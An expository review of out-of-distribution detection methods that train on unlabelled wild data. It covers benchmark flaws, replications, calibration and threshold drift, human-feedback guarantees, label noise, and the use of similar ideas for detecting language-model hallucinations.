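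The problem is worse for ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. For *In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein examined the usual outlier sets by hand. In some sets, more than half the images showed an ImageNet class. At c = 0.5, the ideal detector above would have an FPR95 of 47.5 percent, and a detector that did better would be making errors on known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 images from 64 classes, and checked each image for ImageNet objects.

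Researchers can do a smaller check on any test set by having a person look at 300 randomly chosen images. If none of them shows an ID class, researchers can be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the images in the full set do.

The third problem is that 300K Random Images is a subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew in 2020 after an audit found offensive labels and pictures. They asked researchers to stop using the collection and delete their copies. The WOODS paper (2022) and the SAL paper (2024) both use 300K Random Images.

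The withdrawal doesn't make the measured error rates wrong, but a new paper should use another source, and its results won't be comparable with the published ones. A fair comparison would require running WOODS and SAL again on the new source instead of copying their published results.

### What OpenOOD standardises

The OpenOOD benchmark removes many of these differences by running detectors with shared networks, data splits and code. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes its current design, which reports results for near and far outliers separately. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far sets are SVHN, Textures, Places365 and MNIST's handwritten digits. For ImageNet, NINCO is one of the two near sets. The CIFAR tests don't include either version of LSUN.

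OpenOOD also requires methods that train on outliers to use a common set whose classes don't overlap with those of the test outliers, and validation outliers must be separate from the test set. These rules exclude the seen-outlier setting, so the low averages for WOODS, SAL, LoD and Medix would not qualify. Only results like those that use random web pictures as the wild outliers come close to meeting the rules.

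The 2023 paper includes four methods that train on outliers, but not WOODS: OE, maximum classifier discrepancy, UDG and MixOE (a version of OE that blends outliers with ID images). Maximum classifier discrepancy and UDG can learn from unlabelled mixtures, but the common training set is meant to contain only outliers, so the benchmark doesn't test how well they work when ID images are mixed in. A high rank on the OpenOOD leaderboard is therefore weak evidence about how a method would perform on a real stream.

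The organisers could easily add a test for wild data by publishing a fixed list of labelled images and fixed unlabelled mixtures at two or three values of π, and reusing the existing test sets. Methods that normally train on clean outliers could train on the same mixtures, as OE did in the WOODS experiments.

### Has anyone rerun these methods independently?

Papers sometimes reuse earlier results, so matching figures are not necessarily independent replications. The WOODS and SAL papers report identical results for five ID-only methods because they use the same set of measurements. The matching OE and WOODS averages in the LoD and Medix papers probably also come from a single set of measurements, and LoD's comparison at π = 0.1 uses SAL's published averages.

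The research groups also overlap. Yixuan Li is an author of the WOODS paper, the SAL paper and the energy paper by Liu and colleagues. Katz-Samuels and colleagues thank Xuefeng Du, later the first author of the SAL paper, for help verifying the baselines. This overlap may well have made the comparison more accurate, since the people involved knew the code, but it also means that outsiders haven't checked the results.

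Geng and colleagues ran the published code for OE, WOODS and SAL on their harder tests. SAL beat WOODS on all four tests at π = 0.1, which supports the original ranking. WOODS did less well against OE than in its own paper. It was worse than OE on two of the four tests, and its error on CIFAR+10 was nearly twice OE's. The tests differ from the original ones, so this isn't a failed replication. WOODS may have a real weakness with near outliers, or its settings may have suited the original tests better. Geng and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, LoD, so they had less reason to tune WOODS.

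An independent rerun would still be useful, and it could be limited to two of the five standard sources, Textures and Places365, which account for most of the variation between the wild-data methods. Running WOODS, WOODS-alt and SAL five times each on those two sources, starting from a network trained only on the labelled half, would test both the ranking and the suspicion about the pre-trained network.

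### A short protocol

1. **Fix the data.** Publish the file lists for the labelled, wild, validation and test images. Give every method the same labelled images, including the ID-only methods, and train the starting network on nothing else.
2. **Check the outliers.** Use corrected copies of resized images, and have a person inspect a sample of each test set for ID classes.
3. **Train one detector for all test sources.** Report seen, new and near outliers separately.
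4. **Choose settings from held-out ID and wild images only.** Allow each method the same number of trials.
5. **Set the threshold in advance on ID validation images.** Report the recall it gives on the ID test set along with the FPR.
6. **Rerun the closest rivals** with the same network and number of epochs. Name the exact variant and mark any copied row.
7. **Use at least five runs** and state what the margins mean.

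The template below is filled in with published figures for CIFAR-10 at π = 0.1. "Preset recall" is the recall from step 5, and a dash marks a result that the WOODS and SAL papers don't give.

| Method | Labelled images | Settings chosen with | Runs | FPR95, seen | FPR95, new | FPR95, near | Preset recall | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN+ | 50,000 | – | – | none seen | 10.30 | – | – | 93.19 |
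| OE | 25,000 | Known outliers | 5 | 7.38 | 17.92 | – | – | 94.07 |
| WOODS | 25,000 | Known outliers | 5 | 3.77 | 9.64 | 38.92 (variant unclear) | – | 94.84 |
| WOODS-alt | 25,000 | Known outliers | 5 | 2.76 | – | – | – | 94.71 |
| SAL | 25,000 | – | 10 | 0.71 | 7.50 | 24.51 | – | 93.65 |

The runs and accuracies are those of the seen-outlier experiments, and the near outliers come from classes already present in the wild data.

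## Do the results hold beyond CIFAR and after deployment?

WOODS, SAL and competing methods achieved low error rates on 32-by-32-pixel photographs, using fixed mixtures made by researchers. A deployed detector may receive other kinds of input, be built on a much larger model, and have to keep working as its inputs change.

### A test on apple leaves

In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) tested WOODS on a classifier that sorts photographs of apple leaves into five classes, one healthy and four diseased. Shah trained the classifier, a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet, on 8,527 labelled leaf images. To make the wild data, Shah removed the labels from another 1,505 leaf images and added 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a collection of photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to mislabel with high confidence. The mixing fraction π was about 0.52.

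The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers from three other datasets, so this is the unseen-outlier setting. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| Method | Outliers in training | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | None | 100.0 | 94.2 | 100.0 | 98.1 |
| Energy score | None | 99.5 | 95.6 | 99.6 | 98.2 |
| Five separate yes/no outputs | None | 90.4 | 66.0 | 74.5 | 77.0 |
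| WOODS | Unlabelled mixture | 85.8 | 59.7 | 84.7 | 76.7 |
| OE | 1,600 known outliers | 55.1 | 27.6 | 84.7 | 55.8 |
| Energy training | 1,600 known outliers | 30.6 | 23.1 | 21.2 | 25.0 |
| Extra outlier class | 1,600 known outliers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

WOODS improved on the softmax baseline, but it did no better on average than a classifier trained without outliers that had a separate yes/no output for each class. WOODS also had the lowest ID accuracy, averaging 91.6 percent over the five classes, against 93.4 percent for the baseline.

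OE and energy training had an advantage because their training outliers were labelled as such, but on CIFAR-10 that advantage was small. With random web pictures as the training outliers, OE had an average FPR95 of 5.1 percent when its auxiliary set was clean, and WOODS had 6.5 percent when half of its wild data was ID. The gap on leaves is 21 points, so it probably has another cause.

Training was unstable with settings close to the original ones. One of the penalty parameters grew past 20, validation accuracy fell by 20 percent, and the energy of ID images rose from −8 towards zero. Shah stabilised training by cutting the multiplier's step size from 0.1 to 0.001, raising the limit α from 0.05 to 0.1, and capping the penalty parameter at 5. Shah says the growing penalty made the wild-data term dominate. But if the penalty belongs to the ID constraint, as the change to α suggests, increasing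 it should push ID energies down. A sign error like the one in WOODS's equation 9 or too high a learning rate could produce these symptoms, but identifying the cause would require checking the code.

The near-perfect result for the extra outlier class is the most surprising figure in the table. Shah treats it as an upper bound because the method had labelled outliers, but OE and energy training had the same ones. The result suggests that leaves are easy to separate from other photographs if training goes well. LoD also adds a class but works with an unlabelled mixture, so it would be a natural next method to try.

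The study is small, with limited tuning on one Apple M2 processor and no error margins. It reports the softmax AUROC on flowers inconsistently, as 0.415 in the results table and 0.58 in the text. Most importantly, the outliers in the wild data came from ImageNet-O, not an orchard, where a camera would capture hands, sky, bark and the leaves of other plants. The experiment extends the CIFAR tests to a new subject, but it doesn't test the claim that wild data is useful because it matches the data the detector will receive after deployment.

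### Does wild data help a large pretrained model?

Many recent detectors start from CLIP, a large model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP can classify pictures without any labelled images. The operator supplies a list of class names, and CLIP picks the name that best fits each picture.

"Out of distribution" means something different for detectors based on CLIP. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), a CLIP-based detector should reject pictures that fit none of the class names it is given, regardless of what was in CLIP's training data. Another survey, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), notes that a class described as unknown may already be covered by the text CLIP was trained on. A cathedral is new to a CIFAR network trained only on animals and vehicles,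 but CLIP was probably trained on many pictures of cathedrals paired with the word.

CLIP detectors can use this knowledge in place of outlier images. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a common approach of selecting *negative labels* from a large dictionary such as WordNet. An image's score is the share of the model's confidence that goes to the ID names. For example, if the ID classes "dog" and "cat" have exponentiated match scores of 20 and 4, and those of all the negative labels total 6, the image's score is 24/30, or 0.8. If the image shows a spoon and "spoon" is a negative label, most of the confidence should go to that label and the image's score should be low.

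The dictionary is a kind of wild data made of words, and it has the same contamination problem. It contains "puppy" and "terrier" as well as "spoon". Using "puppy" as a negative label would lower the score of dog images, so the method has to filter out such words, much as SAL has to filter out ID images.

There is reason to expect that unlabelled images would still help. CLIP's features already separate many kinds of object, so a detector could be a single small layer on top of them, with few weights to learn. The guarantees of Blanchard and colleagues hold with less data when the set of possible rules is simpler. Wild images would also show which outliers actually occur, which a dictionary can't.

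But a strong pretrained model leaves less room for improvement, and retraining all of it could damage it. *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) found that training one linear layer on a large CLIP model's fixed features gave an average AUROC 7.3 points higher than fine-tuning the model, across several ImageNet tests. WOODS normally fine-tunes the network, so a version for CLIP might work better if it trained only a small output layer.

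A fair test on ImageNet would give an ID-only detector and a wild-data detector the same pretrained model, labelled images and test outliers, and give only the wild-data detector an unlabelled mixture. There may be no published test of this kind. The main results for WOODS, SAL, Medix and LoD come from much smaller images and networks, and SCONE's ImageNet experiment used only 100 classes. An FPR95 from a CLIP paper can't be compared with SAL's 1.88 percent, because the model, classes and outliers differ. The value of wild data for large pretrained models is therefore unknown, and the CIFAR figures are a poor guide.

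### HaloScope: unlabelled answers from a language model

*HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) applies the same idea to text from language models, which *hallucinate* when they present false statements as true. It describes a deployed model's answers with the Huber mixture, with truthful answers in place of ID images, hallucinations in place of outliers, and π as the share of hallucinations.

HaloScope works much like SAL, but with the model's internal features instead of gradients:

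1. Record the features that the model computes at the last word of each question and answer, and subtract their average over all the unlabelled answers.
2. Find the k directions along which the results vary most.
3. Score each answer by its squared projections on these directions, giving more weight to directions with more variation.
4. Treat answers that score above a cut-off as hallucinations and the rest as truthful, and train a small classifier to distinguish the two groups.

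SAL gets its reference gradient and cut-off from labelled ID images. HaloScope has no labelled set of truthful answers, so it can't hold recall at 95 percent, and the unlabelled data alone aren't enough to identify which of the two groups is truthful. Du and colleagues assume that hallucinations lie further from the average, which is reasonable if hallucinations are a minority. They also use 100 labelled answers to choose the layer, k and the cut-off. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, this leaves about 513 unlabelled answers, roughly five for every labelled one.

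The table compares HaloScope's AUROC with that of the best rival on each dataset. The HaloScope paper's main results don't include FPR95.

| Questions | LLaMA-2-7B: HaloScope | Best rival | OPT-6.7B: HaloScope | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | **78.64** | 67.95 | **73.17** | 63.91 |
| TriviaQA | **77.40** | 75.96 | **72.36** | 71.49 |
| CoQA | **76.42** | 74.70 | **77.64** | 71.23 |
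| TyDiQA-GP | **94.04** | 80.38 | **80.98** | 75.28 |

HaloScope has the highest AUROC in every comparison, though its lead on TriviaQA is less than two points. A classifier trained on the same TruthfulQA answers with full labels reached 81.04 percent. With about 204 test questions, each TruthfulQA AUROC has a standard error of about three points or more, so we can't tell from these results how much the missing labels lower AUROC.

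The directions also seem to carry over between datasets. Directions taken from TriviaQA still gave an AUROC of 76.26 percent on TruthfulQA. However, the final classifier was trained on TruthfulQA answers, so this doesn't show that a finished detector would work on new kinds of question.

Judging which answers are true is also difficult. The HaloScope experiments count an answer as truthful if an automatic measure, BLEURT, rates it as similar enough to a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared labels from ROUGE, which counts overlapping words, with labels from a language model acting as judge, which agreed much better with human judgments. One detector's AUROC fell from 0.852 under ROUGE to 0.584 under the judge. (The paper calls this a 45.9 percent drop, but it divides by the lower figure; relative to the original AUROC, the drop is 31 percent.) Simple measures of answer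 length did about as well as some elaborate detectors. The study didn't retest HaloScope, but it found similar weaknesses in other similarity measures, so results based on BLEURT also deserve some caution.

Later results are mixed. *HalluShift* (2025), which tracks how features change from layer to layer, reports a 4.13 percent improvement over HaloScope on TyDiQA-GP with OPT-6.7B, but a worse result with LLaMA-2-7B. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) starts from a small labelled set and assigns provisional labels to unlabelled answers, so it doesn't have to guess which group is truthful. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark, includes a version of HaloScope that uses labelled training answers to choose the number of directions, the cut-off and even whether a high score means true or false, so its HaloScope results don't measure how well the method works with unlabelled data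 alone.

*PARALLAX* (2026) poses the most serious challenge to HaloScope's results. It reran HaloScope with corrected official code and found an AUROC near chance on every collection it tried. Its best detector was DRIFT, apparently the paper's own. Differences in models, labels or tuning could explain part of the conflict with the original results, but a method that works only under particular conditions is of limited use to an operator. *PARALLAX* also found that detectors transferred poorly between collections. By contrast, *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) found that internal signals of hallucination carried over to other languages and subjects in most of the six models it tested. It tested classifiers trained on such signals, so its results support the existence of a signal more than HaloScope's way of finding it.

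### When a threshold goes out of date

A detector can also get worse even if its code doesn't change. A new camera or a change of season can lower the scores of ordinary pictures, so a threshold set for 95 percent recall rejects more than 5 percent of them.

Suppose the ID scores follow a bell curve, and the FPR is 10 percent. The table shows the effect on a stream of 10,000 inputs, including 1,000 outliers, when the ID scores fall and the outlier scores don't. The last column assumes that the operator lowers the threshold to restore 95 percent recall, and that the outlier scores follow a bell curve of the same width.

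| Fall in ID scores | Recall | ID images rejected | FPR if recall is restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 450 | 10% |
| Half a standard deviation | 87% | 1,135 | 22% |
| One standard deviation | 74% | 2,336 | 39% |

The FPR at the old threshold stays at 10 percent, because it depends only on the outliers. The detector raises more false alarms but misses no more outliers than before. Lowering the threshold restores recall, but the detector then misses more outliers.

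The share of inputs flagged can show that something has changed, but not what. In the second row, it rises from 13.5 to about 20 percent, but a rise in π from 10 to 18 percent would have the same effect with no drift. The mixture identity can't distinguish these cases without the recall on current ID images, and measuring that recall requires someone to label a sample of recent inputs.

### Conformal calibration and exchangeability

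*Conformal calibration* turns the usual choice of threshold into an exact guarantee. Take n labelled ID images that played no part in training and compute their scores. For a new input with score s, calculate

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below s) / (n + 1)

and reject the input if p is at most 0.05. With 99 calibration images, the detector rejects an input if at most four of them score as low as it does.

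The guarantee holds because a new ID image that is statistically interchangeable with the 99 calibration images is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. Its chance of being among the five lowest is therefore 5%, whatever the score function or the distribution of scores. Ties can only make rejection rarer.

The guarantee that the detector rejects at most 5 percent of ID images assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that reordering the images does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition, but drift breaks it. If the calibration images date from summer and the new one from winter, the new one is more likely to rank low, and the detector will reject more than 5 percent of ID images. Recalibrating on recent ID images restores the guarantee while conditions stay the same, but a person has to confirm that those images are ID.

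The 5 percent is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set may give a recall slightly above or below 95 percent, although stricter versions of the method allow for this. More fundamentally, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) point out in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* that these methods limit how many ID inputs a detector rejects but give no guarantee about how many outliers it accepts.

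### Limiting missed outliers with human feedback

Vishwakarma and colleagues guarantee the other rate. Their system keeps the FPR below a limit such as 5 percent and makes recall as high as it can within that limit. It works with any score, and it gets its information about outliers from an expert who checks inputs while the detector is in use:

1. At first, the detector rejects everything, and the expert labels every input.
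2. Later, the expert labels every rejected input, and each accepted one with a small probability, 0.2 in the experiments.
3. After each label, the system estimates the FPR for every possible threshold.
4. It adds a safety margin to each estimate and picks the lowest threshold for which the total is at most 5 percent.

Without the random checks in step 2, the expert would never see the outliers that the detector accepts. Suppose 1,000 outliers arrive and the detector accepts 100 of them. The expert sees the 900 rejected outliers and about 20 of the accepted ones. Each of those 20 counts as five, so the estimated FPR is 100/1,000, or 10 percent.

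The safety margin shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of outliers found. It has to hold at all times and for all thresholds at once, because the system repeatedly uses the data to choose its threshold again. Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the FPR stays within the limit at every step after an initial period. The proof assumes that the inputs are independent, that their distributions don't change and that the expert is always right. Changes in π or in the ID images affect recall but not the FPR, so the limit on missed outliers should still hold under the kind of drift that makes a 95-percent threshold unreliable.

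The proven margin is too wide to be practical. With δ = 0.2 and 1,000 candidate thresholds, the detector would need roughly 17,000 outliers before it could accept anything at a 5 percent limit. The experiments instead use a narrower margin of the same form, with constants chosen by simulation. In tests with invented scores, the detector began to accept inputs after about 1,770 at π = 0.2 and 14,167 at π = 0.025. In both cases that is about 354 outliers, nearly fifty times fewer than the proven margin requires. The good results therefore support the narrower margin, which the formal guarantee doesn't cover.

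On CIFAR-10, with scores and outliers from the OpenOOD benchmark, the system kept the FPR at or below 5 percent while the outliers stayed the same. A fixed threshold at 95 percent recall far exceeded that limit, and the adaptive method sometimes did too when it ran without a safety margin.

The expert's workload can be heavy. In the test with invented scores, the best possible recall at a 5 percent FPR is 89 percent. At π = 0.2, even a perfectly placed threshold would send about 4,200 of every 10,000 inputs to the expert: 1,900 outliers, 875 rejected ID inputs and about 1,445 random checks. That may be acceptable for brain scans, the paper's example, but not for a photo service. A score that separates ID inputs from outliers better would reduce the number of rejected ID inputs, so a detector trained on wild data could help.

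The guarantee no longer holds when the outliers change. In one experiment, the outliers were digits, house numbers and textures for the first 50,000 inputs, then changed to photographs that look more like CIFAR-10. The FPR rose above 5 percent until the system had received enough of the new outliers. Using only the most recent outliers shortens this period, but having fewer outliers widens the margin and lowers recall. A more cautious option is to reject every input again once the system detects a change.

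*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) also updates the score. It periodically trains a small network on the ID data and the outliers found so far, then sets the threshold as before. On CIFAR-10, starting from the energy score, this eventually raised recall by more than 40 percent compared with updating only the threshold, while the FPR stayed below 5 percent.

However, when the outliers switched from Places365 to CIFAR-100, ASAT at first exceeded the limit by more than the system with a fixed score did, because its score had specialised in the old outliers. It then recovered and reached a higher recall. WOODS showed the same weakness when the test outliers were new, but ASAT has an expert to correct it.

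### Detectors that learn from their own decisions

Asking an expert is expensive, so some methods update on the test stream without labels. Vishwakarma and colleagues mention one, ETLT, which fits a linear regression to test inputs to correct their OOD scores. Such updates can adapt the detector to new conditions quickly, but they can also train it on its own mistakes.

Even resetting the threshold to follow drift can lower recall. Suppose that every month an operator sets a new threshold that keeps 95 percent of the images the detector accepted that month. The accepted images already exclude the lowest-scoring ID images, so each update rejects another 5 percent of the ID images that were still being accepted. If the accepted images include no outliers, recall falls from 95 percent to 74 percent after five updates and 57 percent after ten, even though the stream hasn't changed.

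Training on the detector's decisions has a similar effect on the score. A detector with 95 percent recall might accept 55 percent of a new kind of outlier, roughly the rate for WOODS on CIFAR-100. At π = 0.1, it would reject 900 of every 10,000 inputs, of which 450 are ID images and 450 are outliers. If it trains on all 900 as outliers, half of those labels are wrong. The 9,100 images it accepts include 550 outliers, so training on all 9,100 as ID images teaches it to accept more outliers of the same kind.

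WOODS is less exposed to this problem because it treats all wild images alike, regardless of what an earlier version of the detector decided, and its labelled ID images limit how many familiar images it can learn to reject. But those labelled images can go out of date, and training then counts drifted ID images as evidence of outliers. ERD avoids carrying errors forward by starting again from the original classifier for each new batch.

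ASAT shows that a milder form of feedback remains even with an expert. Its experiments use the same outliers to train the score and to estimate the FPR, which can make the estimate too low. Its formal guarantee covers a different version, which estimates the FPR only from inputs that arrive after the score has been trained.

### Wrong labels in the training data

The methods also assume that the classifier was trained on correct labels. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) tested 20 ID-only detectors on 396 classifiers, most of them trained with some wrong labels. Some of the errors came from real annotators and others were synthetic.

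The median AUROC fell by more than five points when only 9 percent of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong. Errors spread randomly over all images usually did more harm than the same number of human errors, which tend to concentrate on ambiguous images. Detectors that measure distances between features were the most robust, and stopping training early helped almost all of them.

Much of the loss in detection performance comes from misclassified ID images. For maximum softmax, the median AUROC between these images and outliers was about 50 percent, no better than guessing. Overall AUROC is an average over ID images, so it falls as the classifier makes more mistakes. For example, a detector with an AUROC of 95 percent on correctly classified images and 50 percent on the others would have an overall AUROC of 92.8 percent if the classifier were 95 percent accurate, but 77 percent if it were 60 percent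 accurate.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues didn't test wild-data methods, but SAL looks vulnerable to wrong labels. Its filter sets the cut-off so that 95 percent of the labelled images score below it. If 9 percent of those images have wrong labels, and the filter uses the labels to compute gradients, the highest-scoring 5 percent could all be mislabelled. The cut-off would then be far too high and the filter would miss many outliers, unless the network had memorised the wrong labels. WOODS may be more robust, because its detection losses use only the fact that an image is ID, not its class.

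### Deliberately contaminated wild data

Wild data comes from whoever uses the system, so someone could try to send inputs that make the detector reject familiar images or accept particular outliers. The label-noise study covers only accidental errors. The 2023 CLIP study found that even models with billions of parameters failed to detect outliers that an adversary had altered, but the altered images were test images, not training data. Neither study measures how much deliberately contaminated wild data would harm WOODS or SAL.

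An operator can detect a fall in recall by testing the detector on a trusted set of labelled ID images collected separately from the stream. It is harder to notice that the detector has learned to accept certain outliers, because ID images can't reveal this. The operator needs a separate set of known outliers or random human checks of accepted inputs. Limiting how much any one source contributes to the wild data and keeping an earlier version of the detector for comparison would also reduce the risk.
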